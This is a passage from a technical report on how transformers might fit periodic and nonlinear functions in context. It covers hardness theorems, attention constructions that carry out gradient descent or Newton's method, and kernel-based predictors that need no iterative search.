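Irregular inputs mostly remove the problem. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* gives the example of a noisy wave with a period of 0.01, sampled at gaps between 2 and 18. More than 250 cycles pass between the closest two samples, but the periodogram still has one clear peak at the right frequency. The frequency limit is 1/(2p) cycles per unit, where p is the largest step of an evenly spaced grid that contains every input.

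Rounding the inputs sets a minimum for p and therefore a maximum for that limit. The prompts of Vacareanu and colleagues print inputs to two decimals, so all the inputs lie on a grid of step 0.01. The limit is then at most 50 cycles per unit, and any faster wave gives the same outputs as some slower one. The waves in Original #1 have frequencies of 0.025 and 0.03 cycles per unit, so aliasing is not a concern there, but their closeness is more of a problem. They differ by half a cycle over the whole range, and a peak in the periodogram is about one cycle wide, so the two peaks would merge. Song and Li had this resolution problem in their shortest series, of 25 points, where the two frequencies differed by three quarters of a cycle.

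A short list of examples causes trouble even without a grid. If height and shift are free, nearly every frequency fits two examples exactly. Three examples at x₁, x₂ and x₃ leave one condition on the frequency:

y₁ sin(ω(x₃ − x₂)) − y₂ sin(ω(x₃ − x₁)) + y₃ sin(ω(x₂ − x₁)) = 0

The left side crosses zero repeatedly as ω grows, so the equation has many solutions. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.841) and (2.5, 0.598) lie on the wave sin x. To within rounding, they also lie on 1.78 sin 2.65x and on another wave with a frequency near 4. At x = 2, sin x is 0.91 and 1.78 sin 2.65x is −1.48, and the three examples give no reason to prefer either. A predictor that chooses sin x does so because of a prior assumption, such as that low frequencies are more common.

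A fourth example at x = 3.5 would separate the two, since sin x gives −0.35 there and the other wave gives 0.26. But if noise shifts that output by more than 0.31 toward the other wave, the other wave fits the four examples better than sin x does, and the global minimum is at a wrong frequency. More examples make this unlikely, though Rice and Rosenblatt (1988), in *On Frequency Estimation*, warn that the usual large-sample formulas for the accuracy of such estimates need great caution at moderate sample sizes.

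A finite set of examples also makes the loss surface rougher. With 50 random inputs and no noise, the loss at a frequency far from the truth typically differs by 0.16 from its large-sample value of about 1, simply because of where the inputs happened to fall. That is slightly more than the depth of the first false valley in the table, so a 50-example prompt can have additional false valleys. The true frequency still has a loss of exactly zero.

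### Hardness theorems for many inputs

False valleys are not the only obstacle. The ripples in the first formula come from the sharp ends of the input range. If the inputs instead follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the loss for high frequencies becomes

loss ≈ 1 − exp(−σ²(ω − ω\*)²/2)

which has one valley around ω\* and no ripples. But it flattens out extremely fast. With σ = 2.89, which gives the same spread as a uniform range of length 10, the slope at a guess that is off by 2 is about one millionth. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would move the guess by a ten-millionth in its next step.

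Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, turned this flatness into a theorem about inputs with many dimensions. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The target applies a periodic function ψ to the dot product of x and a hidden list w\*. The theorem has the following conditions:

- ψ has period 1, takes values between −1 and 1, and has bounded variation, meaning that its total rise and fall over any finite interval is finite.
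- The inputs follow a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. More exactly, the square root of each component's density must have a Fourier transform concentrated near zero, with at most a share t(s) of its size beyond distance s.
- The hidden list w\* has a fixed length 2r and a direction chosen uniformly at random, and d is at least some constant.
- At the parameter setting in question, the predictor's own sensitivity to its parameters has a mean square of at most G.

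Under these conditions, the variance of the gradient over the possible choices of w\* is at most

c₂G · (exp(−c₃d) + t(r) + t(2r) + t(3r) + …)

where c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. For Gaussian inputs the bracket shrinks exponentially in d or r², whichever is smaller. The gradient is then practically the same whichever target produced the data, so following it cannot reveal the target. A second theorem covers any iterative method that receives gradients with an error of up to δ, where δ is the cube root of the largest such bound over all parameter settings. With probability 1 − p, what the method returns after at most p/δ steps does not depend on w\* at all. It makes no difference what kind of network one trains, which *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) also stresses for targets of this form.

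Shamir's result covers only methods that use gradients. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) rules out many of the others. Its target is cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩), where w is a hidden unit vector, ⟨w, x⟩ is its dot product with the input, and γ is the frequency. The inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and γ is at least 2√d and grows no faster than a power of d. An adversary may add an error to each output of size at most β, which shrinks like one over a power of d.

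They show that any polynomial-time algorithm that beat the best constant prediction by even a modest margin of one over a power of d would also yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular array of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no such quantum algorithm exists and base encryption schemes on that belief. Unlike Shamir's result, this one depends on that unproven belief, but it covers every efficient method.

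The difficulty depends on the noise. If the errors are below exp(−(d log d)³), which is far smaller than any rounding in a prompt, Song and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs only d + 1 examples. It works out how many whole cycles each example has gone through, then solves a system of linear equations. For larger errors, up to a small constant, they give a slow method that tries a dense set of directions and counts how many examples fit each one. Its running time grows like exp(d log(γ/β)), up to a constant in the exponent.

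These results don't settle the case of a single input. In both papers the length of the hidden list is fixed and only its direction is unknown. In one dimension the only directions are plus and minus, which give the same function for a cosine, so there would be nothing left to learn. The problem is hard because a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. With d = 1, even the slow method takes only a power of γ/β steps, and Shamir's term exp(−c₃d) is no longer small. The regression formulas from the previous section have between one and five inputs, so we can conclude little about them from theorems with unspecified constants and a growing d.

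Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) do treat an unknown frequency in one dimension. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, they considered waves ψ(ax) whose frequency a is a random whole number below A. The variance of the gradient falls roughly like 1/√A, so the frequencies must be exponentially high before the gradient becomes as uninformative as it is in Shamir's setting. They derive that a method using approximate gradients needs substantially more than about A^(1/6) steps to tell the frequencies apart. This lower bound is weak, since it is about 10 steps for a million possible frequencies, ignoring constants and logarithms.

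Training went worse in their experiment than the bound alone implies. They trained a small network on 1,000 examples of a sawtooth wave, with inputs between −100 and 100. For large A, its error did not fall below 1/12, the error from always predicting the mean. They did not build the sawtooth form into the network. A program with that form built in could try every whole number below A and keep the one that fit.

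## Can a transformer run an iterative fit within one forward pass?

Attention layers can carry out gradient descent on a linear model, and small transformers trained on linear regression learn a similar or faster algorithm. For gradient descent on a nonconvex loss, the evidence so far is a proof that suitable weights exist. Most other work on nonlinear functions, including a well-known experiment with sine waves, first reduces the problem to a linear fit.

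### One gradient step in one attention layer

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It uses linear attention, which is standard attention without the softmax function, so the layer multiplies each value by the raw dot product of a query and a key instead of a softmax weight. It also assumes that each solved example has its own token, which holds both its input and its output.

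With one feature, an example token is the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the token for the query is (x, 0). The hand-written weights make every token's key and query equal to its input, and every example's value equal to minus its output. They also scale the sum by η/N, where η is the learning rate and N the number of examples. The layer then changes the second entry of each token by

−(η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ · x

where x is that token's own input. Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 has (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ as its first new guess, so the layer subtracts w₁x from every second entry. In an example token, this leaves y − w₁x, the error that remains after one gradient step. In the query token, it leaves −w₁x, which is the prediction with its sign reversed.

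For the one-feature prompt from the start of this report, with η = 0.2, the entries develop as follows:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −2.06 | −0.64 | 1.62 |
| Second entry at the start | −81.93 | −25.33 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −43.82 | −13.49 | −29.97 |
| After layer 2 | −23.45 | −7.16 | −45.99 |
| After layer 10 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −64.28 |

The second layer can have the same weights as the first. It takes a gradient step with the remaining errors in place of the original outputs, which gives the same result as a second step on the original data. For this query, the guesses w = 18.50 and w = 28.39 give the predictions 29.97 and 45.99. After ten layers the prediction is 64.28, close to the 64.40 from the least-squares formula.

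The tokens represent the fit through the remaining errors and the prediction, and none of them contains the parameter w. A researcher who searched such a network for a stored copy of w would therefore not find one, even though the network was running gradient descent.

With several features, the keys and queries become lists of inputs, and nothing else changes. The construction also allows a nonzero first guess w₀. Each example's value is then w₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and the query token starts from −w₀x.

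In a text prompt, inputs and outputs are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an extra attention layer can copy each output into the token of its input using the tokens' positions. When they trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and outputs, it reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two, and training took about ten times longer. Shortly before the accuracy jumped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it had learned to copy. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

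### What a trained layer learns

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random, noiseless linear regression tasks. Each task had ten examples with ten inputs each. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the regression weights from a normal distribution. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step from zero, using the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks.

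On 10,000 new tasks, the layer and one gradient step made almost the same predictions. They also responded almost identically to small changes in the query, which for a linear predictor means that their fitted weights nearly agreed. Even with the best learning rate, one gradient step removes only about half of the squared error of always predicting zero, whereas the least-squares formula would remove all of it. The layer reproduces these large errors, so it is not using the formula.

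They also compared the layer's trained weights directly with the hand-written ones. Linear attention leaves one scale undetermined, because multiplying one pair of matrices by a number and dividing the other pair by it doesn't change the layer's output. After correcting for this, they averaged the two sets of weights, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals.

When inputs came from a wider or narrower range than in training, or the true weights were larger or smaller, the trained layer's loss rose in step with that of gradient descent. The layer had been trained to be applied only once, and when it was applied repeatedly, both it and gradient descent quickly diverged. When each update was shrunk to three quarters of its size, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

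Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explain this result with a proof. They show that one linear attention layer trained on random linear regression reaches its lowest possible training loss by implementing one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, so the step can be longer in some directions than in others. For several layers, they show only that implementing one such step per layer is a critical point of training, where the slope of the training loss is zero, and a critical point need not be the best solution.

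This is strong evidence about one layer, but a single step is not iteration. One gradient descent step from zero weights gives the fixed expression (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which von Oswald and colleagues note can also be read as kernel smoothing, a kind of averaging over similar examples. To support the argument for an internal optimiser, a transformer would have to take several steps that build on each other.

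The match is also looser in standard transformers. A single softmax layer with one attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) was less accurate than a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because the unwanted parts of their softmax weights almost cancelled out, but were still less accurate. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers and is common in language models, worsened the match.

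### Why deeper models matched GD++

With more layers, the trained models did better than plain gradient descent with as many steps as the models had layers. The shape of the loss helps explain how. A bowl-shaped loss may be steep in one direction and shallow in another. The steep direction limits the learning rate, since too long a step overshoots, and progress in the shallow direction is then slow. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. It is 1 for a round bowl and high for a long, narrow valley.

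Von Oswald and colleagues found that the deeper models matched a variant they call GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer changes the inputs themselves:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

Here X has one column per example, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and γ is a small number. The same attention layer can perform both steps, because its value can carry the input as well as the output. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, the change makes that curvature λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large curvatures much more than small ones.

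For tasks with 25 examples, the reported curvatures range from 0.097 to 7.7, and the trained γ is about 0.099. The formula turns 0.097 into 0.095 and 7.7 into 0.43. The largest possible new curvature is about 1.5, so the worst-case condition number falls from about 80 to about 16. The next gradient step can then make progress in all directions at once.

A model that applied one trained layer twice aligned with GD++ almost perfectly, and averaging its weights with hand-written GD++ weights again left the loss unchanged. A model with five different layers also matched GD++ closely once η and γ were tuned separately for each layer, but averaging the weights no longer worked. The evidence for the five-layer model comes from its predictions, and having ten tuned parameters makes it easier for GD++ to match them.

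### Faster methods than gradient descent

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that transformers can also compute the closed-form solution. They start with four operations that a single layer can perform: moving numbers between tokens, multiplying, dividing and taking weighted sums. A fixed number of layers using these operations is enough to take one gradient step on one example.

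A similar block can update a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The update uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which adjusts a known matrix inverse to account for one more example. Repeating the block for every example gives the exact ridge regression solution. A network built this way works step by step, but it evaluates a formula without gradient descent.

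They also trained transformers of different depths on linear tasks with eight inputs. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares. When there were fewer examples than inputs, so that many weight lists fit perfectly, the deep models made predictions like those from the smallest of these lists. Least squares with the usual generalised inverse and gradient descent run from zero to convergence both select that list, so this agreement does not distinguish between the two methods.

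They trained small networks called probes to recover quantities from the transformer's internal numbers. In a problem with four inputs, the probes could recover Xᵀy at around layer 7 and the fitted weights at around layer 12. That order is consistent with both the closed-form solution, which multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse, and an iterative method that refines the inverse. The probes therefore show that the model computes something like a regression, but not which method it uses.

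Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the layers with a specific method of that kind. Iterative Newton's method starts from a rough guess M at the inverse of S = XᵀX and repeats

M ← 2M − MSM

then predicts with w = MXᵀy. It is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With one feature, M is a single number and the rule becomes v ← v(2 − 4.65v), the division rule from the earlier discussion of closed forms.

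On the same prompt, gradient descent with η = 0.2 leaves 0.535ᵀ of its error after T steps. Newton's method with a first guess of 0.1 starts with a relative error of 0.535 and squares it at each iteration, so after k iterations the error is 0.535 to the power 2ᵏ. Four Newton iterations therefore leave the same fraction of error as sixteen gradient steps, and ten leave the same fraction as 1,024.

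Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on tasks with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a separate output stage for each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer was equivalent to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

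Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, including three to set up the first guess and five to read out the prediction. The trained model can't be using this exact construction, because matching about 21 iterations would take 29 layers and it has 12. They claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, since BFGS, another such method, matched the layers similarly. They also mention later work by Vladymyrov and others, in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. GD++ also resembles an early stage in a series for the inverse, so the gradient descent and Newton's method accounts of trained transformers are more similar than their names suggest.

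### How many steps fit into the layers?

The number of layers gives a limit that does not depend on reading the network's insides. Suppose the condition number is 100 and the error in the shallowest direction has to fall to a thousandth of its starting value. If the learning rate is one over the largest curvature, each gradient step leaves 99% of that error, and 0.99ᵀ first drops below 0.001 at T = 688. Other methods need fewer steps:

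| Method | Steps for condition number 100 and error 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 1/largest curvature | 688 |
| Gradient descent, best constant learning rate | 346 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate tuned separately for each step | 38 |
| Newton's method, first guess proportional to S | about 17 |
| Newton's method, first guess proportional to the identity | 10 |

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and the largest GPT-3 model has 96. A language model needs some of its layers to read digits, match outputs with inputs and produce the answer. If each step takes a layer, plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate needs too many layers to reach this accuracy, but Newton's method does not.

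The third row weakens the case against gradient descent. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so training can give each one a different learning rate. In theory, 38 steps with well-chosen rates are enough, which is too many for a 12-layer model but not for GPT-3. A model can also stop early and accept a larger error. The limited number of layers therefore rules out long runs of simple steps, but some gradient-based methods remain possible.

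Fu and colleagues tested such a case with inputs from a distribution with a condition number of 100. Half the directions had a hundred times the variance of the other half, and the directions changed with each prompt, so the network couldn't store one correction that worked for every prompt. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge. The 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, close to the number it had matched on inputs that varied equally in all directions. Both step counts are higher than in the table, probably in part because a few dozen examples usually have a worse condition number than the distribution they come from.

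Ordinary regression prompts can be far worse conditioned. For Friedman #2, the impedance function from earlier, one input runs up to 1,759 and another from 0 to 1. A linear fit to these raw inputs has a condition number of at least three million. At that condition number, gradient descent with the first learning rate in the table would need over 20 million steps, while Newton's method would need about 25. Most of this problem disappears if the network first rescales the inputs.

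These results all concern linear functions and transformers trained specifically for the task, and researchers dispute whether pretrained language models work the same way. Still, the results show that a transformer can perform an effective iterative fit within one forward pass when the loss is convex.

### The sine-wave experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues extended their construction to nonlinear functions by placing a small network before the attention layer. The network turns each input x into a list of features m(x), and the attention layer takes a gradient step on

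L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W·m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

This is linear regression on the features. The network's trained weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, so only W has to be found, and the loss is convex in W.

Each task in the experiment was a sine wave y = a·sin(x + ρ), with a drawn between 0.1 and 5 and ρ between 0 and π. The model received ten points with inputs between −5 and 5. It mapped each token to 40 numbers, passed these through a network with one hidden layer of 160 units, and then applied one linear attention layer. All of these weights were learned in training.

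The comparison model was the same kind of feature network, but with the attention layer replaced by one explicit gradient step on the output weights. Both models started from the same random weights. After training, they made nearly the same predictions before using the examples and changed them in nearly the same way afterwards. Their losses also matched. This shows that attention can learn, through training, to do the job of a gradient step on learned features.

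The sine-wave experiment tells us little about whether a transformer can search a nonconvex loss, because the frequency is 1 in every task. Every wave is then a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, so the feature network has to provide only two useful features, which it can learn once for all tasks. The task is also easier because the phase ρ covers only half a cycle. The waves therefore don't average to zero, and the best prediction before seeing any examples is a cosine with an amplitude of about 1.6.

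With exact sine and cosine columns, one well-tuned gradient step from zero would remove about nine tenths of the squared error on average. The step uses only averages over the examples, and ten random points are enough to get those roughly right.

If the frequency varied between tasks, fixed features could still keep the fit convex, but they would have to cover every frequency that might occur. For frequencies up to 10 on this input range, that takes roughly 32 features. Ten examples can't determine 32 weights, but they are usually enough to determine the height, shift and frequency of a single noise-free wave. A model that predicted such waves accurately from ten points would therefore need to use the fact that only one frequency is present, which a linear fit to fixed features doesn't do.

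### Attention that builds the features

Attention layers can compute the features themselves, without a separate network. In *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct layers that use position codes to pick out two particular entries and multiply them. Repeating this turns each input x into the exact powers 1, x, x², and so on up to a chosen degree. Another version builds splines, the simplest of which need only two attention layers for the whole task.

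The last layer then makes its prediction in one go. If v(x) is the list of powers, the output is

ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ v(xᵢ)ᵀ · Σ₀⁻¹ · v(x)

where Σ₀ contains the average products of the features over the whole distribution of inputs. The inverse is therefore stored in the weights, and the network never inverts a matrix computed from the prompt. The expression is the same as one preconditioned gradient step from zero, the form that Ahn and colleagues found to be best for a single layer.

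Storing the inverse shortens the calculation but assumes that the examples in the prompt are typical of the training data. In the one-feature prompt, the mean square of the two inputs is 2.33. If the training inputs had a mean square of 3, this method would estimate w as 92.49/3, or 30.8, instead of 39.75. With more examples, the prompt's mean square approaches the training value and the error shrinks. Hsu and colleagues prove bounds on this error that depend on the length of the prompt and the amount of training data, and test the theory on artificial regression tasks.

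The central result is an existence proof. The inner problem is convex because the features are fixed. The result also gives a transformer a way to predict a curved function without any repeated steps. Polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, so the method is not limited to data from a polynomial.

### Gradient descent on a whole function

A transformer can also avoid choosing features and adjust its predictions directly. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, replace the dot products in attention with a kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction starts as f(x) = 0 everywhere, and each layer changes it to

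f(x) + r · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · K(x, xᵢ)

where r is the step size. The bracket is the current error at example i. Each layer therefore raises the function around examples where it is too low and lowers it where it is too high, with the largest changes close to those examples. If K is the ordinary dot product, this is the construction of von Oswald and colleagues again.

For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.841) and (2.5, 0.598) lie on sin x. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and r = 0.6, the first three layers give predictions of 0.62, 0.72 and 0.77 at x = 2. The predictions settle at 0.85, compared with a true value of 0.91. The three points also lie on faster waves, as shown in the discussion of ambiguous examples. The method does not estimate a frequency, but its prediction is close to sin x because this kernel favours smooth functions.

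Although the function is curved, this is descent on a convex loss. The prediction is always a weighted sum of one kernel curve per example, and the squared error is bowl-shaped in those weights. There is also a closed-form answer. Let k be the list of similarities between the query and the examples, 𝐊 the table of similarities among the examples and y their outputs. The layers then converge to

kᵀ𝐊⁻¹y

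for a small enough step size, and in the example this formula gives 0.85 directly.

Cheng and colleagues prove that this limit has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction if the functions come from a Gaussian process with the same kernel. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and the kernel determines how strongly those outputs vary together. They also prove that weights of this form are stationary points of training, under symmetry conditions and restrictions on the weights. In the less restricted case, the layers also rescale the inputs between steps, much as GD++ does.

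In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, three-layer models trained with 30 examples per prompt mostly approached these weights. In a few cases some matrices stayed some distance from them, and the researchers could not tell whether training had got stuck or had found another solution. They also varied the form of attention and the kernel that generated the data. Among the forms other than softmax, accuracy was best when the attention matched the kernel. Softmax attention did best on data from an exponential kernel when there were few layers and many examples. They suggest this is because softmax needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently.

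Their conditions also cover outputs from a randomly drawn two-layer neural network. Fitting the parameters of such a network is a nonconvex problem, but the trained model could predict the network's outputs by descent in function space, without estimating those parameters. A model's success on this kind of data is therefore weak evidence that it performs a nonconvex search. The same applies to the results of Vacareanu and colleagues, who also gave language models data generated by neural networks.

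### Descent on a nonconvex loss

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the main construction for running gradient descent on a nonconvex loss. It first shows that a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L gradient steps on a wide range of smooth convex losses, including logistic loss. It then extends the method to two-layer neural networks, whose loss is nonconvex, using about two transformer layers per gradient step.

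The extra work is easy to see from the gradient. For a small network ŷ = Σ vₖ·s(uₖx), where s is a smooth curve applied by each hidden unit, the squared-error loss has the slopes

- for each outer weight vₖ: (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) · s(uₖxᵢ)
- for each inner weight uₖ: (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) · vₖ · s′(uₖxᵢ) · xᵢ

where s′ is the slope of s. The transformer has to work out the small network's output for every example before it can average these products over the examples. It also has to keep the current values of all the uₖ and vₖ in its temporary lists of numbers. In the linear construction the remaining errors were enough, because a linear model's next update depends on the parameters only through those errors. Here the slope for uₖ depends on uₖ and vₖ themselves.

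If each step takes two layers, a 96-layer model could take at most 48 steps and a 32-layer model at most 16. Minimizing the easy nonconvex loss (uv − 1)² from a start near its saddle point took about 30 steps, which would require about 60 layers. Fitting a neural network usually takes far more steps, although a trained transformer could start from a better first guess and use a better learning rate.

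Accuracy is another difficulty, because a transformer only approximates each gradient and so introduces a small error at every step. For convex losses, Bai and colleagues show that the accumulated error grows at most linearly with the number of steps, but their proof uses the stability of smooth convex problems, which is not guaranteed for nonconvex ones. Near the saddle of (uv − 1)², a tiny error can decide whether descent ends at (1, 1) or at (−1, −1). Both are perfect fits, but on the loss surface of a fast sine wave, a similar error near a ridge could send the guess into a false valley.

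A transformer that runs exact gradient steps can still get stuck in a poor local minimum, because it would follow the same path as any other gradient method from the same first guess. It might avoid this by descending from several guesses in parallel and keeping the best result. The selection step could be modelled on a construction by Bai and colleagues, which fits ridge regression with several different penalties to some of the examples, tests each fit on the rest and uses the one with the smallest error. In their experiments, a trained transformer came close to the best possible accuracy on tasks with two different noise levels, which call for different ridge penalties. Those tasks were linear, so the results support selection between convex fits but do not test gradient descent on neural networks.

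Bai and colleagues also prove that training on a moderate number of tasks can yield models that predict about as well as the transformers they construct. This guarantee covers only the size of the errors, so a trained model could meet it with a different algorithm. Their construction for two-layer networks shows that a transformer could search a nonconvex loss within a forward pass, but not that a trained transformer does.

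## How can a nonlinear function be predicted without any iterative search?

In a regression prompt, the model has to predict only one number, the function's output at the query, so it does not need to find the function's parameters. There can be a formula for that output even when there is none for the best-fitting parameters. This undermines the second step of the argument for internal optimisation, which is that a nonlinear function takes iteration because its best-fitting parameters have no formula.

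The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is an average over every function that could have produced the examples. Each function's value at the query is weighted by the function's probability given the examples. Computing this average doesn't require picking a single best function, so there is no need to search for the minimum of a loss surface. For some families of functions the average has a short formula, but for others it has far too many terms to compute.

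Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, prove that for every such rule whose output changes continuously with the examples and the query, there is a transformer that approximates it to any desired accuracy on a bounded range of inputs. The number of attention heads and the length of each token's list of numbers do not grow with the accuracy, but the theorem sets no limit on the number of layers. It also doesn't address whether training would find that transformer's weights.

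### Averaging nearby outputs

The simplest rule is nearest neighbours, which finds the few examples whose inputs lie closest to the query and averages their outputs. Kernel smoothing replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that fade with distance:

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2h²)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights fade with distance from the query. Suppose the examples are sin x at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and h is 0.5. For a query at 2.5, the examples at 2 and 3 each get 49% of the weight, and those at 1 and 4 get 0.9% each. The prediction is 0.52, while the true value is 0.60. For a query at 6, nearly all the weight goes to the last example, so the prediction is −0.76, while sin 6 is −0.28. The rule interpolates tolerably but cannot extrapolate, because beyond the last example it only repeats the last output.

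One softmax attention layer can compute this. Softmax already turns scores into positive shares that sum to one, so the layer only needs scores that fall with squared distance. If the query list is (x, 1)/h² and each key is (xᵢ, −xᵢ²/2), their dot product is

(x·xᵢ − xᵢ²/2)/h²

which equals −(x − xᵢ)²/2h² plus a term that is the same for every example and drops out. In the example above, the scores at 2.5 are 0, 8, 12, 12 and 8, and softmax turns them into the shares just given. The squared input in the key is essential here. With the raw inputs alone the scores would be 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the layer would always pick the largest input.

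The squared term is unnecessary if all input vectors have length one. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) analyse this case in *Softmax > Linear* and show that the layer's output equals one gradient step in the kernel's feature space, with a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query. The single softmax layers they trained came close to this solution, but on classification tasks rather than regression.

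Trained transformers can do much more than average the examples nearest to the query. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, then tested it on prompts in which each input kept the same sign across all the examples. The query's signs were chosen independently, so it almost always had a different combination of signs from the examples. The transformer's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Averaging the three nearest neighbours did far worse.

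### The Gaussian-process formula

Kernel smoothing can never predict anything above the highest output in the prompt. Gaussian-process regression, also called kernel ridge regression, removes that limit by taking account of how similar the examples are to one another:

ŷ = k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

This is the formula kᵀ𝐊⁻¹y from the work of Cheng and colleagues, with the noise variance σ² added to each example's similarity with itself.

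With the same five points, a bandwidth of 1 and no noise, the formula gives 0.60 at 2.5, correct to two decimals. At 1.6, where sin x is 1.00, it gives 1.01, while the kernel smoother gives 0.87. At 6 it gives −0.15, and its predictions approach zero further out.

Extrapolation depends on the kernel. The kernel cos(x − x′) treats inputs a whole cycle apart as identical, and with a noise variance of 0.01 it predicts −0.28 at x = 6, which is correct to two decimals. But this kernel has the frequency built in, and using it amounts to ridge regression on the columns sin x and cos x.

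The formula requires inverting one matrix, which has one row per example. A transformer may well approximate that inverse by repeated correction, as the earlier constructions do, but this iteration would solve a convex problem with a single solution, without searching for the parameters of a nonlinear function.

This distinction affects how to interpret an experiment that seems at first to support the argument for an optimiser. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions generated by random neural networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units. With 100 examples in the prompt, its error was 0.17. A network of the same shape, trained on those examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, had the same error. The transformer also predicted linear functions, which it had never trained on, about as well as a gradient-trained network did.

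Yet a kernel formula should do as well on both tasks. Averaging over random networks of this kind gives the kernel

K(x, x′) = |x|·|x′|·(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/π

where |x| is the length of the input list and θ the angle between the two lists. A standard large-sample approximation then gives the errors in the last column:

| Functions in the prompt | Examples | Transformer | Network trained with Adam | Kernel formula (estimate) |
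|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Linear | 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Linear | 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

These errors do not show whether the transformer adjusts the weights of an implicit network or computes something like the formula, which never estimates those weights.

### When fixed similarities are not enough

Nearest neighbours, kernel smoothing and the Gaussian-process formula with a fixed kernel all predict a weighted sum of the known outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. In another experiment by Garg and colleagues, a trained transformer did better than any rule of this form could.

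The functions were decision trees. Each tree branches four times, each time on the sign of one of 20 inputs, and ends in one of 16 leaves, which holds the output. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used package that adds up the predictions of many trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received the signs directly.

The best kernel for these trees is s⁴, where s is the share of coordinates whose signs match between two inputs, because s⁴ is the chance that a random tree sends both inputs to the same leaf. By the same approximation as before, even this kernel leaves an error of about 0.63, so the transformer must use the outputs to decide which examples matter.

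A trained transformer could predict a decision tree's output without searching through possible trees. The data had no noise, so two examples in the same leaf have exactly the same output. A network could group the examples by output, note which input signs each group shares, and give the query the output of the group it fits best. That takes a few comparisons, all of which attention can make in parallel. Ordinary tree-fitting software does not use this shortcut, and no one has shown that the trained transformer does.

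### Scoring many candidates at once

A different route keeps a stock of candidate functions in the network's weights and lets the examples choose among them. Write fₘ for the candidates, and suppose that they were equally likely beforehand and that the noise is normal with variance σ². The best prediction is then

ŷ = Σ πₘ·fₘ(x), where πₘ is proportional to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − fₘ(xᵢ))²/2σ²)

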